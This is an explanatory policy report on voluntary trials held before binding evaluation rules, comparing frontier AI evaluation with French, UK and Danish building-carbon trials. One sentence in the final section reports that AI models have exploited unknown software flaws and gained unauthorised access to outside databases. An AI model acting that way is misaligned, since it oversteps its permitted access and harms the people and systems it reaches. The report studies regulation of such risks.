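# Voluntary trials before binding AI safety evaluation requirements

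## What a voluntary trial is and where AI evaluation stands

Governments require the makers of many products to test them before sale, and a government considering such a requirement sometimes runs the test first with companies that volunteer. A voluntary trial is a time-limited run of an evaluation or certification scheme with parties who chose to join, meant to inform a later decision. That decision is usually whether to create a binding requirement, which is a legal duty to undergo an evaluation or reach a stated result, enforced by a penalty or a ban on sale.

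An evaluation is a test or structured examination of an AI system, a building or a company's practices against stated questions or criteria. The assessor carries out the evaluation. The assessed party is the company whose product or practice is examined and which the later rule would bind. In AI, the debate is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. An evaluation might test whether a frontier model can find and exploit a software flaw that nobody has reported.

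Many government experiments fall outside the definition because the participants did not choose to join. The Penn Program on Regulation's materials for a 2019 workshop on policy pilots list federal examples, including the "tick-size" pilot of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. That pilot widened the smallest price step at which some smaller companies' shares could trade, and the companies could not opt out. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a closer case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way of generating evidence for future policy. But the developers it covers are legally required to comply, so it is not a voluntary trial, even though legislators hope to learn from it.

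Companies that volunteer may be better prepared, richer or more careful than the companies a later rule will cover. If so, their results will be a misleading guide to how the rule would work, an error called the selection effect. A voluntary trial can also easily lose its connection to the later decision. An organiser can prevent this with a conversion rule, which states before the trial which results would lead it to make the requirement binding, revise it or drop it. Without such a rule, the organiser can interpret almost any result as support for what it already wanted to do.

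### Labels, sandboxes, grace periods and pledges

Four other arrangements look enough like a voluntary trial to cause confusion.

Unlike a trial, a permanent voluntary label has no end date and is not set up to inform a later decision. ENERGY STAR, the US government's mark for energy-efficient products, is a familiar example. *Market Development* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes how companies may seek certification to display the mark on products that meet strict efficiency requirements. A manufacturer can still sell a refrigerator that misses the standard, but without the mark. Labels sometimes feed into law. One commenter told NTIA that LEED, a certification for green buildings, had given lawmakers an objective standard to tie building regulations to. This was a by-product of LEED, which would have continued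 without it.

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision and guidance, sometimes with relief from penalties. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 that let firms try new financial products on real customers. A sandbox mainly tests the firm's product, and perhaps how well it fits existing law, whereas a voluntary trial tests the evaluation itself. An organiser may therefore learn a great deal from a trial in which every product performs well but the assessors cannot agree on how to score them.

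A grace period begins after lawmakers have decided to impose a requirement. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state law on powerful AI models, in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 legal notice on Mondaq, gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Developers can practise complying before then, and officials can observe. But even if the practice goes badly, the duty starts on the date in the statute unless the legislature amends it.

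A company's own pledge can be the hardest of the four to distinguish from a trial, because it may include deadlines and an outside examiner. The Trump administration's AI accord, whose signatories include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has both. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance a month later. These deadlines are for putting controls in place. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and nothing in the White House statement that CNA reports ties the auditors' findings to a later rule.

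One of these categories can turn into another over time. A trial that nobody closes in effect becomes a label. A pledge could form the basis of a trial if the companies agreed to a common evaluation and a regulator committed to acting on the results.

### The five parts of an evaluation requirement

Whoever writes a requirement to pass a test has to settle who it covers, the test method, the threshold, the assessor and the consequence of failing. The threshold is the result that separates a pass from a fail or triggers a further duty. A trial can examine these five parts separately.

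The US rule on bicycle helmets has all five. *Bicycle Helmets*, a guide for businesses from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household goods, begins with coverage. The rule applies to any headgear that a company markets as protecting a bicycle rider, whatever its shape. It does not cover a helmet sold exclusively for skateboarding or baseball, but it does cover a multi-sport helmet if a reasonable consumer could conclude from the advertising that cycling is among its uses.

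Most of the guide describes the test method. It covers side vision, whether the helmet stays on in a fall and whether the straps hold, but the central test is of impact. The tester needs at least eight helmets of each size, and keeps two at room temperature, two in the cold, two in heat and two under water. The tester then fixes each helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it onto an anvil. The helmet must hit the flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, which takes a fall of about two metres, and the hemispherical and curbstone-shaped anvils at about 4.8 metres per second. The tester drops four of the helmets four times each, hitting a different place each time, and the other four once, which makes twenty drops for each size.

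The helmet fails if any sample, under any of the conditions, shows a peak acceleration above 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity).

Adult and children's helmets face the same drop tests and the same 300 g limit, but the law sets different rules for who may test them. Manufacturers can assess adult helmets themselves. They must label each helmet to certify that it complies, and must base the label on a "reasonable testing program". LegalFix's *Certification testing*, a copy of the relevant regulation, shows that manufacturers may define these programmes themselves, within limits, and that using an independent tester is optional. For children's products, CPSC's *Initial Testing* states that a third-party laboratory accepted by the commission must test every one. An archived copy of CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* lists bicycle helmets among the products covered, with an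 effective date in February 2010.

As for the consequence, a helmet that fails any of the requirements violates the Consumer Product Safety Act, and selling it is unlawful.

Suppose the commission were starting again with volunteers. To try out the method, it could send the same helmet model to two laboratories and see whether their readings agree. To try out the threshold, it could test helmets already on sale and count how many would fail at 300 g and how many at 250 g. It could have a manufacturer and an outside laboratory test the same model, then compare their results to see how much the choice of assessor matters. It could also check coverage by finding out whether makers of multi-sport helmets can tell that the rule applies to them. The consequence of failing is harder to try out, because a volunteer who faces a real ban on sale can leave. A voluntary trial can therefore record who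 would have failed, but it can't show how companies behave when failing would stop them selling a product.

When CPSC issued the helmet rule under a 1994 act of Congress, it derived requirements from one or more existing voluntary standards for helmets. Drafters of frontier AI rules have less to draw on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and industry frameworks and finds four duties in all of them: to adopt a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to reduce them. None of these duties is a common test with a pass mark. Who should do the assessing is also contested. CSIS reports that legislators in both California and New York put third-party evaluation into their bills and then removed it. This evidence suggests that drafters have made the most progress on the parts of the requirement that don't need measurement.

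### Evaluation, certification and audit

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or company has met set criteria. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) points out that an evaluation has to come first, since the body needs something to base its statement on. Evaluation without certification is also common, and may produce a score or a list of weaknesses, leaving others to decide whether the result is good enough.

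Everyday usage is looser than this. Under the US rule, the label on an adult's bicycle helmet is a certificate, even though the helmet's manufacturer issues it. On the stricter definition, the label is a declaration by the assessed party. A child's helmet comes closer to certification, because results from an outside laboratory must support the manufacturer's statement. When an AI company announces that its model "meets" some standard, it likewise matters who examined the model and who signed the statement.

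Certification can also be voluntary or compulsory. When the law requires it before release, NTIA treats it as a form of licensing. Some commenters told NTIA they wanted licences for high-risk foundation models (large models on which other products are built), usually to guard against catastrophic risks. OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Several other commenters argued that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors, who can less easily afford the process. NTIA thought it impractical to certify all AI systems and did not settle how to balance proof of safety against easy entry to the market. Part of this dispute is about cost, which a voluntary trial could measure if some small companies took part.

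An audit is an independent examination of a company's claims and practices, which is broader than a test of one product. *Bicycle Helmets* requires a little of this in its record-keeping rules, under which manufacturers must keep their test records and produce them for the commission within 48 hours of a request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes much broader audits for AI, in which auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole and keep their assessments up to date through continuous monitoring. If an evaluation found that a model reliably refused to help with a cyberattack, an auditor would also want to know whether the company released the version that the assessor tested, who inside the company could have overruled a bad result, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

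A trial of an audit therefore requires far more from volunteers than a trial of a single test, because assessors need to see documents and talk to staff. The audit being tried would also be only partly developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes some elements of its scheme as ready to pursue now and others as needing years of investment and development.

### Why regulators of AI reach for trials

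The best reason for a voluntary trial is probably that the test methods are immature. A laboratory that doubts a helmet result can buy another eight helmets and drop them from the same height. An AI model's score, however, can change with the wording of the instructions, the software tools the assessor provides and the number of attempts allowed. A low score may mean only that the assessor did not know how to elicit the ability. If a legislature writes a poor method into law, companies will spend money on passing the test, and the public will learn little from the results. A trial lets the regulator find the method's faults while no company's right to sell depends on the outcome.

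Regulators also need the companies' technical expertise. Ziosi notes that frontier AI companies hold much of it, which is why SB 53 lets them design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check it. Companies that volunteer for a trial bring that expertise, but the people best able to say what a sensible test looks like often work for a company being assessed, which has an interest in the result.

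The speed of change is a more mixed argument for trials. Frontier models change within months, so a detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect. For this reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, concludes that governments should begin with mandatory disclosure. A trial is a different response to the same problem, but its results can also go out of date. If an evaluation is tried out for eighteen months on volunteers' models, the results will describe models that their makers have since replaced. The trial will still show whether assessors got the access they needed, how long the work took, and whether two teams reached the same finding. This favours keeping trials short and using them to test procedures rather than particular pass marks.

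Ziosi describes the underlying difficulty as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting risks serious harm. A voluntary trial gives a regulator some evidence but takes time, so the dilemma remains. Whether the evidence is worth the wait depends on what the regulator does not yet know and on what could go wrong in the meantime.

### The position in December 2026

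US federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. The newest federal testing framework stems from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order sets no end date for the testing and names no later decision for it to inform, so by itself it does not create a voluntary trial in the full sense. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 impose binding duties that are in force or have a start date.

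## How building standards were trialled before they were fixed

France's trial of carbon limits for buildings was meant from the start to inform a later decision, whereas the US framework for testing frontier models names no such decision. In late 2016 the French environment ministry announced an experiment called E+C- ("positive energy, less carbon"), which would test a new way of assessing buildings on real projects. The ministry was already planning to introduce RE2020, a binding regulation for new buildings, in 2020.

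According to ADEME, the French state agency for energy and the environment, the rules for new buildings had for thirty years covered only five uses of energy: heating, hot water, cooling, lighting and ventilation. RE2020 would add the greenhouse gases that a building causes over its whole life, including those from making its concrete and its boiler. Joseph (2019), in *De l'expérimentation E+C- à la RE 2020*, a presentation by an official in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, explains that the experiment came first because the calculation method was new and needed testing, and because its cost was an open question. DREAL Pays de la Loire's *E+C-*, a presentation from a regional office of the ministry, also lists training the industry as an aim.

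The decision to regulate had therefore come first. What remained open was how to measure a building's carbon and where to set the limits.

### The French energy and carbon scores

Each participating building received an energy score and two carbon scores. The energy score, called the BEPOS balance, is the non-renewable energy the building uses in a year minus the renewable energy it exports. It counts every use of energy, including appliances.

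The ministry divided the energy score into four levels. Buildings could reach Energy 1 and Energy 2 mainly through good insulation and efficient equipment. Energy 3 usually required renewable energy as well, and a building at Energy 4 had to produce as much energy as it consumed.

The carbon scores came from a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a building's emissions over fifty years. The assessor lists every product and piece of equipment in the building, looks up its emissions per unit in a national database called INIES, multiplies by the quantity and adds the results to get the products score. Adding the emissions from energy use, water and the construction site gives the whole-building score. To reach either of the two levels, Carbon 1 and Carbon 2, a building had to meet that level's limits on both scores.

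The figures in INIES varied in quality. Manufacturers and trade associations submitted data on their own products, and independent third parties verified the data. Where no such data existed, the assessor had to use a default value, which the ministry had deliberately set high. Suppose a building has 500 square metres of partition wall. The walls add 5 tonnes to the products score if the manufacturer has published a figure of 10 kg of CO2 per square metre, but 7.5 tonnes if the assessor has to use a default of 15 kg.

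The first carbon limits were based on little evidence. ADEME explains that they drew on HQE Performance, an earlier exercise that covered about a hundred homes and offices. The ministry still expected Carbon 1 to be undemanding, and the DREAL presentation describes it as easily attainable, which E+C- would test.

### Who put buildings forward

The ministry offered a label to projects that did well and set up a public database to collect results. The buildings in the database came from owners who declared them voluntarily, applicants for the label, social landlords who had answered calls for projects, and OBEC, a programme that ADEME funded.

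On 6 June 2019, Joseph reports, the database held 813 new buildings: 510 houses, 183 apartment buildings, 48 offices and 72 others. The charts in a later presentation by the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire, *De l'expérimentation E+C- à la RE2020*, cover 1,025 buildings. ADEME noted that this was still a smaller sample than the officials who wrote the previous regulation, in 2012, could use. They could draw on many buildings with an existing low-energy label.

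Houses made up 63 per cent of the database in June 2019, so the evidence was strongest for the kind of building that is simplest to assess. The ministry had 48 examples of offices and 72 "others", which covered every remaining type.

The selection effect was a larger problem. Most of these owners had come forward on their own, and those who wanted a low-carbon label had probably chosen their materials with the score in mind. Their buildings could show that a limit was achievable, but not how an ordinary developer's building would score.

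### OBEC and the buildings already finished

ADEME launched OBEC in 2017 to support the experiment and to test the method on a common basis. It paid a lead consultancy in each of the thirteen regions of mainland France to carry out the E+C- calculations on about twenty recently completed buildings and to help the designers of about ten more. ADEME's *Objectif bâtiment bas carbone* puts the programme's budget at 3 million euros. By the end of 2019 the consultancies had finished 224 calculations, 52 per cent of them on non-residential buildings such as schools, offices and hospitals.

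The finished buildings were less than five years old, and their designers had worked to the 2012 rules, which set no carbon limit, although some owners had wanted low-carbon buildings anyway. The results could therefore show how buildings designed to the older rules compared with the proposed limits, unlike results from projects designed to reach Carbon 1. A rough equivalent in AI would be to run a new evaluation on models that companies had already released.

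OBEC also changed the assessor. Owners who declared a building voluntarily could rely on their own consultants, whereas in OBEC ADEME was paying.

The results were much worse than one would expect from the ministry's description of Carbon 1. In the Occitanie region, 20 of the 29 buildings assessed missed Carbon 1 and none reached Carbon 2. *Objectif Bâtiment Énergie Carbone en Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes* (Lasne, Fouquet and Talon, 2020) reports that more than 80 per cent of projects in that region missed Carbon 1, a finding that held across all building types, construction methods and choices of energy supply.

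Energy scores were good in both regions, but the way projects were selected favoured good scores. Lasne and colleagues explain that projects were chosen partly for better energy performance than the law required. ADEME says the owners of many of the Occitanie buildings had wanted to go beyond the 2012 rules. Owners had also responded to a call for projects, so they were volunteers of a kind. The sample was not neutral on carbon either, since Lasne and colleagues note that many of the selected projects made heavy use of plant-based materials. OBEC was therefore not a random sample of French construction. This makes the poor carbon scores more striking, because many of the owners had tried to do better than the law required.

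In the national database 57 per cent of buildings were at Carbon 1, against 31 per cent in Occitanie. Volunteers' enthusiasm may explain some of the gap, but homes also made up 85 per cent of the database and only 38 per cent of the Occitanie sample, and the database included OBEC's own buildings. Nussbaumer and Talon (2019), in *Synthèse Nationale OBEC Partie Qualitative*, a national summary of the consultancies' experience, report that the consultancies suspected other assessors of being less strict, particularly in choosing which environmental data to use. With all of these differences, we can't tell from the two percentages how much of the gap came from the buildings and how much from the people scoring them.

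### Why good buildings scored badly

The OBEC consultancies' work suggested that the measurement was the reason 80 per cent of buildings missed the limit. A regulator could otherwise conclude from that figure that the limit was too strict.

When a building missed Carbon 1, the products score was usually the reason. ADEME found that the great majority of the Occitanie buildings would have passed on the whole-building score alone. The products score depended heavily on default values. In the consultancies' studies, an average of 47 per cent of a project's elements were default data. In Occitanie, the consultants estimated that the defaults had raised the products score by 14 to 27 per cent. Nationally, replacing the most influential defaults with manufacturers' data lowered the score by an average of 15 per cent.

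Omissions caused an error in the opposite direction. The consultancies could enter only about 75 per cent of a project's elements, and anything an assessor left out counted as zero. Nussbaumer and Talon point out that, perversely, a building scored worse the harder its assessor worked to find every component. Some consultancies proposed counting an assessment as complete only if it covered at least 85 per cent of the lines in the contractors' price schedule, but two assessors could still have gone into different levels of detail within each line.

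These errors produced some strange rankings. One project held the third level of BBCA, a French low-carbon building label, but reached no E+C- carbon level because many of its materials had no published data. A concrete tower with seventeen storeys above the ground floor and standard finishes reached Carbon 2. The scores of timber buildings with plant-based insulation often disappointed their owners, partly because the method gave no credit for the carbon that plant materials store. Nussbaumer and Talon warned that the best scores might go to the buildings with the fewest default values, whatever their real emissions.

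If the ministry had relaxed Carbon 1 until most OBEC buildings passed, it would have been compensating for missing data, and the limit would have become too easy as manufacturers supplied it. OBEC's detailed records were more useful than its pass rate because they showed where the numbers had come from.

### Ten days per calculation

Assessors also had plenty of more ordinary complaints. In Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, Joseph reports, each carbon calculation took more than ten days. Much of this time went on rearranging the price schedule line by line, because the E+C- method divided a building into categories that rarely matched those in the contractors' documents. Even then, the schedule might list only "concrete", when the database contained many kinds.

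The data sheets also caused problems. A sheet for paint might omit the number of coats it assumed. One sheet gave a boiler's emissions per boiler, while another gave them per kilowatt-hour, so the assessor had to guess how much energy to enter. Some data sheets for concrete disappeared from the database because nobody had verified them, then returned once they had been verified. A designer who had specified a product for its low emissions could not be sure that its data would still exist when the building was finished.

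Uploading the results was also slow. The database's website did not show the next page of questions until the user had completed the current one, and it logged users out without saving their work.

Two of the complaints were more fundamental because they concerned what the rule would encourage. The first was that the method needed detailed quantities, which designers have only once they have made the main choices about structure and materials. By the time they learned their score, it was late to change much. The second was that the method divided emissions by floor area. Making a building smaller reduces its total emissions, but the outer walls do not shrink in proportion, so emissions per square metre go up and the developer looks worse for building less.

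The energy half of the experiment produced few comments of this kind. It extended the 2012 method, which the consultancies already knew how to use. This suggests the trial was most valuable for the newest rules.

Participants were nevertheless positive about E+C- overall. They liked the principle and appreciated being able to send comments to the ministry. Nussbaumer and Talon report that consultancies doubted this goodwill would last under a regulation. People forgive odd results in an experiment, and most of these participants had chosen to take part.

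### From E+C- to RE2020

At the end of 2018 the ministry set up expert groups to work on the method. ADEME counts sixteen, while Joseph lists fifteen. Many of their subjects match the assessors' complaints. Separate groups dealt with how complete an assessment must be, default data, carbon stored in materials, and which floor area to use. In spring 2019 four consultation groups from the construction industry began giving their views on the method, the data, the feasibility of the limits, and training.

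The ministry planned to settle the method in the summer of 2019 and the limits in the autumn. The order mattered because a limit calibrated on the old method would have meant something different under the new one. Because participants had uploaded their calculation files as well as their final levels, the CSTB, the national building research centre, was able to analyse the whole database using the revised method and present the results in November 2019. The ministry was also hiring consultancies to model possible requirements. The same volunteers' buildings were thus used first to find faults in the old method and then to inform the limits for the new one.

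Some of the changes had little to do with the trial. ADEME says RE2020 would differ from E+C- partly because of laws that parliament passed after the experiment had begun, including a housing law, ELAN. According to the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire, RE2020 aimed to keep the life-cycle approach, give credit for carbon stored in materials, extend the use of renewable heat and take better account of comfort in summer. The credit for stored carbon addressed one of the most common objections from OBEC.

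The same presentation lists three remaining risks: missing environmental data, disproportionate costs, and an industry without enough training when the rule took effect. E+C- had revealed all three. The ministry could improve the method on its own, but only manufacturers could supply the data missing from the database behind it, and they supplied it voluntarily.

### The UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard

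The UK pilot also dealt with carbon in buildings, but no regulation was due to follow it. Nine organisations, including the professional bodies for architects, surveyors and structural engineers, wrote the UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard. They wanted a single definition of a "net zero carbon" building because owners were using the phrase to mean different things. They published a pilot version in September 2024.

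The standard limits a building's energy use, the refrigerants in its cooling equipment, and its embodied carbon, which is the emissions from making and assembling its materials. It also sets a target for generating renewable electricity on site and restricts burning fossil fuels there. An owner has to show how the building performs in use, not just how its designer predicted it would perform.

According to RIBA (2025), the architects' professional body, the standard's developers set the limits by looking at measured performance and asking experts what was feasible, then comparing the results with a model of what the whole UK building stock could emit within the national carbon budget. If participants in a pilot find a limit too hard to meet, the organisers can relax it only as far as that budget allows.

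#### Recruiting the awkward buildings

In January 2025 the organisers asked for more projects, especially in healthcare and other building types that few applicants had offered. They also wanted retail, hotels, sports buildings, data centres and warehouses, and owners planning to refurbish. David Partridge, who chairs the standard's governance board, said that many owners had held back because they thought their buildings already had to meet the limits. He told them that a building designed three years earlier was welcome even if it would fail, because the organisers wanted to know by how much.

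The Construction Industry Council's *Feedback from the UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard Pilot* (2025) confirms that owners entered typical buildings as well as their best. This was a simple and sensible way to correct for volunteers' usual tendency to favour their best buildings. But owners still chose which buildings to enter, and those with no interest in net zero had little reason to take part.

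In *Flying the standard*, Dasgupta Shekhar (2025), who managed the testing programme, counts 228 projects from 134 owners, covering all thirteen sectors in the standard. New buildings made up 57 per cent of the projects, retrofits 31 per cent and existing buildings 12 per cent. Later accounts give totals of 216 and 205 projects, with the same 134 owners.

The projects' stages of development matter more than the exact total, because the standard judges buildings on measured performance and only 24 per cent of the 228 projects were in use. Another 42 per cent were still in design, 28 per cent were under construction and 6 per cent had just reached completion, so three-quarters of the sample had no performance to measure.

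#### Opinions on limits and cost

Between April and August 2025, participants applied the standard to their projects, filled in a technical survey and discussed problems with the people who wrote it. They did not receive a pass or a fail, because the standard had no verification process yet.

In the survey Tooher-Rudd reports in *Pilot feedback readies UK NZCBS for lift-off*, 76 per cent of respondents thought the limits on upfront carbon (the embodied carbon emitted before a building opens) for new buildings were at the right level or not ambitious enough, and 69 per cent thought the same of the limits on energy use. For retrofits, the figures were 85 per cent for energy and 83 per cent for embodied carbon. For science and technology buildings, however, 80 per cent of respondents called the energy limits too ambitious. Across all sectors, 56 per cent thought the renewable electricity target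 was too ambitious.

The organisers took the survey as evidence that the limits were achievable. It is weaker evidence than the French calculations, because it records what participants thought of the limits, and an owner can consider a limit reasonable and still miss it. Some individual projects showed how this could happen. Building Engineer's *Net zero standard* describes a warehouse development in Doncaster that had the top rating under BREEAM, an established environmental certificate. Its team concluded that it would fall short on several of the new standard's requirements, including those on energy use, fossil fuels, refrigerants and on-site renewables. As with the French building that held a low-carbon label, the older certificate may have been generous, or the new standard may have different requirements. The second explanation clearly plays a part here, since the new standard covers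 measured energy use after a building opens.

Participants also struggled to collect data. More than a third said they could not supply all the material quantities required for the embodied carbon sections, according to BCIS (2025), a provider of construction cost data. Where a building had several tenants, 73 per cent said they could not carry out separate embodied carbon assessments for each tenant's works. The team behind Theatr Clwyd, an arts centre in Wales, found its records easy to obtain because work was still under way, but warned that gathering them afterwards would be much harder. It also saw a need for a new coordinator role to manage the evidence from design through to occupation.

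The published feedback contains little about cost. Participants told the organisers that the standard had to be cost-effective for the industry to adopt it widely, but the organisers' public summaries give no cost per building. The clearest warning came from social housing. Tooher-Rudd's *Piloting the UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard* describes a conference where an architect working on deep retrofits in Cambridge said that meeting the standard across the sector would take significant funding. She also doubted the organisers' modelling assumption that 98 per cent of homes would be retrofitted by 2050. If she is right, the problem lies in the calculation that produced the limits, and no single project could have revealed it.

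#### What Version 1 changed

The organisers published Version 1 in March 2026. CIBSE's *The UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard Version 1 is here* (2026), from the building services engineers' institution, describes the core as largely unchanged. Most of the revisions make the standard easier to use:

- Landlords and tenants of offices can now seek verification separately, where nobody can verify the building as a whole.
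- A high rating under NABERS UK, an energy rating for offices, or certification to the Passivhaus low-energy standard can count as evidence for some requirements.
- An optional check at completion shows whether a building is on course to meet the standard, although the owner may not claim conformity on that basis.
- The rules explain when an owner may reduce the renewable electricity target, for example because neighbouring buildings shade the roof.

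The organisers also reviewed the limits, paying most attention to sectors where participants had objected, while keeping the total within the carbon budget.

The pilot did not test the assessors, so the first paying customers will find out whether two verifiers would agree about the same building. The organisers chose Bureau Veritas, a certification company, to design the verification process and approve verifiers. Specification Online's *Major updates from the UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard* (2025) reports that Bureau Veritas will be the only administrator for the first two years. Verification opened on 28 July 2026, almost a year after the pilot ended.

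The standard is still voluntary. Its pilot tested whether people could follow the instructions, find the data and work within the limits, but not how developers would behave if the standard were mandatory.

### Denmark's voluntary sustainability class

In Denmark the trial and the law overlapped. The housing minister launched the voluntary sustainability class in May 2020, three years after the construction industry jointly proposed one. The class had nine requirements that might later enter the building regulations. They included a life-cycle carbon assessment, a comparison of lifetime costs, records of fuel and waste on the building site, and limits on noise from ventilation in homes. A guide on file with Folketinget, the Danish parliament, provided for a two-year test phase, but the test ran until the end of 2023.

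*Evaluering af den frivillige bæredygtighedsklasse* (Wahedi, Lind and Haugbølle, 2024) is the official evaluation of the voluntary sustainability class, carried out at Aalborg University. Owners enrolled 76 projects, 39 of them residential, and uploaded their own documents and measurements. All but one project submitted something, though most documented only some of the requirements, and about a quarter of the projects were unfinished when the test ended. The foundation Realdania gave grants to about half of the projects. In a later presentation of the results, also titled *Evaluering af den frivillige bæredygtighedsklasse*, Haugbølle (2026) says the grants clearly helped recruitment.

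On 5 March 2021, ten months after the launch, the government agreed with other parties to phase in carbon limits from 2023 and tighten them up to 2029, without waiting for the evaluation. The evaluators' first half-yearly progress report was due in the same quarter, so the politicians can have had very little evidence from the trial. The number came from outside the trial. *Den frivillige bæredygtighedsklasse* (2020), by the Danish green think tank CONCITO, records that an industry climate partnership had already proposed a general limit of 12 kg of CO2 per square metre per year in spring 2020. CONCITO thought that practical evidence was still needed to confirm it.

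Since 1 January 2023, Bygningsreglementet, the Danish building regulations, has required a life-cycle calculation for new buildings that fall under the energy rules, and has set a carbon limit for those above 1,000 square metres. The limit was 12 kg of CO2 equivalent per square metre per year, with an optional low-emission class at 8 kg.

The trial's results on that limit came in July 2024. Among new buildings above 1,000 square metres, 78 per cent were below 12 kg in the owners' calculations at the start of the project, but only 55 per cent were in the final calculations. Part of the fall may be due to a change in the sample, because fewer projects had reached the final stage. Even so, a regulator who had looked only at the early calculations would have overestimated how many finished buildings would comply. If the government had had this evidence before 2023, it might have chosen the same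 limit, but it would have expected more failures.

The trial could still influence the details of the rule, because the agency in charge received progress reports in 2021 and 2022, while officials were preparing it. Companies also gained practice with a calculation that was about to become compulsory. In that respect, the later part of the trial worked like the grace periods described earlier.

The other eight requirements lacked political agreement, and Wahedi and colleagues found that none had led to a similar rule. The results explain why a regulator would hesitate to adopt some of them. Fifty-five per cent of the projects failed to provide the required comparison of lifetime costs, and many of the rest treated it as a formality. Background noise made it difficult to measure the ventilation systems. Tests of room acoustics were inconclusive because the reports seldom stated whether the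 rooms were furnished. One project submitted 143 safety data sheets for its materials and another submitted two, and the evaluators could not say which was better. If any of these requirements had gone straight into law, builders would have paid to produce evidence that nobody could interpret.

Denmark also did more than the UK to measure the cost of compliance. Owners reported an average of 307 kroner per square metre for advice and documentation and 344 kroner for extra building work. Haugbølle puts the total at about 3 per cent of construction cost but calls the evidence weak. The figures were self-reported and varied widely.

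The three trials gave their organisers different amounts of influence over what came next, as the following table shows.

| | France: E+C- and OBEC | UK: Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard pilot | Denmark: voluntary sustainability class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Test the method and limits for a planned regulation, and train the industry | Test whether owners could use a new industry standard | Test nine requirements that might enter the building regulations |
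| **Participants** | 813 new buildings by June 2019, mostly houses; OBEC completed 224 calculations by the end of 2019 | 228 projects from 134 owners at first count; 205 or 216 in later accounts | 76 projects, about half with grants from a foundation |
| **Assessor** | Owners' consultants; in OBEC, consultancies paid by ADEME | The participants themselves, with no verification | Owners supplied the evidence; Aalborg University evaluated it |
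| **Duration** | Launched November 2016; OBEC ran from 2017 to the end of 2019 | Pilot version September 2024; testing April to August 2025 | May 2020 to the end of 2023 |
| **What changed** | Expert groups revised the method; the CSTB re-analysed the database before the ministry set limits | Separate routes for landlords and tenants, credit for other certificates, revised limits | Life-cycle calculations and carbon limits entered the regulations; the other eight requirements did not |
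| **Did it become binding?** | Yes, through RE2020, in revised form | No; the standard remains voluntary | In part; the government agreed on carbon limits ten months into the trial |

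## Deciding whether to hold a trial and what it must settle

Denmark's politicians agreed on carbon limits ten months into a trial that ran for more than three years, so most of its evidence came too late for the main decision. A government that wants to make an evaluation compulsory can decide in advance whether to legislate at once, hold a trial first, or pass a law with a delayed start and hold the trial before the law takes effect.

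The case for legislating at once is strongest when the harm is already happening and a usable test exists. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues note that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect more incidents as models improve. Some reforms are also hard to try on a small scale. The British government considered piloting NHS foundation trusts, which are hospitals with more freedom from central control. But a health minister told Parliament that piloting would not achieve reform as radical as the government wanted, and that the government would instead learn from the first wave of hospitals (Hansard, 2003). A binding law also produces evidence, from reluctant companies as well as willing ones.

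The case for holding a trial first is that laws are hard to correct. In *Trying It Out*, a review of pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) observed that by the time a policy becomes law, it often contains compromises too complex to reopen. He advised departments to weigh the time and money a pilot takes against the greater risk of building avoidable flaws into the policy. In one of his examples, officials used 159 privately owned homes and 30 new ones to test a pack of documents that sellers would assemble before putting a home on the market. The pilot revealed problems with sales earlier and showed that the report on a home's condition needed changes. The evidence also reassured some opponents, but the scheme was still waiting for parliamentary time when Jowell wrote. A government that holds a trial first has to allow for this kind of wait in addition to the trial itself.

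Passing a law with a delayed start avoids the wait. It can also give the regulator legal powers during the trial, and companies have a reason to take part because they know a requirement is coming. But the law may set details that the trial should examine. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting only the duty and its start date in the law, and leaving the test method and the threshold to the regulator. France did something similar with E+C-, when the ministry had decided to regulate but had not settled the method or the limits.

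### Weighing better evidence against delay

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a trial is worth its delay. Suppose a badly designed rule would cause society a loss of 100 units, through wasted effort and harm it fails to prevent. Suppose the chance of ending up with such a rule is 40 per cent without a trial and 15 per cent with one. The trial then reduces the expected loss from 40 units to 15, a benefit of 25. Suppose also that each year of delay causes a loss of 20 units, because harm continues that a rule would probably have prevented.

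A one-year trial costs 20 in delay and leaves society 5 better off. An eighteen-month trial costs 30 and leaves it 5 worse off. The break-even point is 25 divided by 20, or 1.25 years, which is fifteen months. In general, a trial is worth holding if

(chance of a bad rule without a trial − chance with one) × cost of a bad rule > yearly cost of delay × length of the trial in years

The cost of running the trial belongs on the right-hand side too, though it will usually be small by comparison.

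A real regulator would have only rough guesses for these numbers, but the calculation still shows which disagreements matter. Officials considering a one-year trial don't have to agree on the exact cost of delay, only on whether it is above or below 25 a year.

Faster AI progress makes delay more harmful, because companies release more capable models while no rule applies. If the harm doubles to 40 a year, the break-even point falls to seven and a half months. If the findings also go out of date, so that the trial only cuts the chance of a bad rule to 25 per cent, the trial is worth 15 and must finish within four and a half months to break even.

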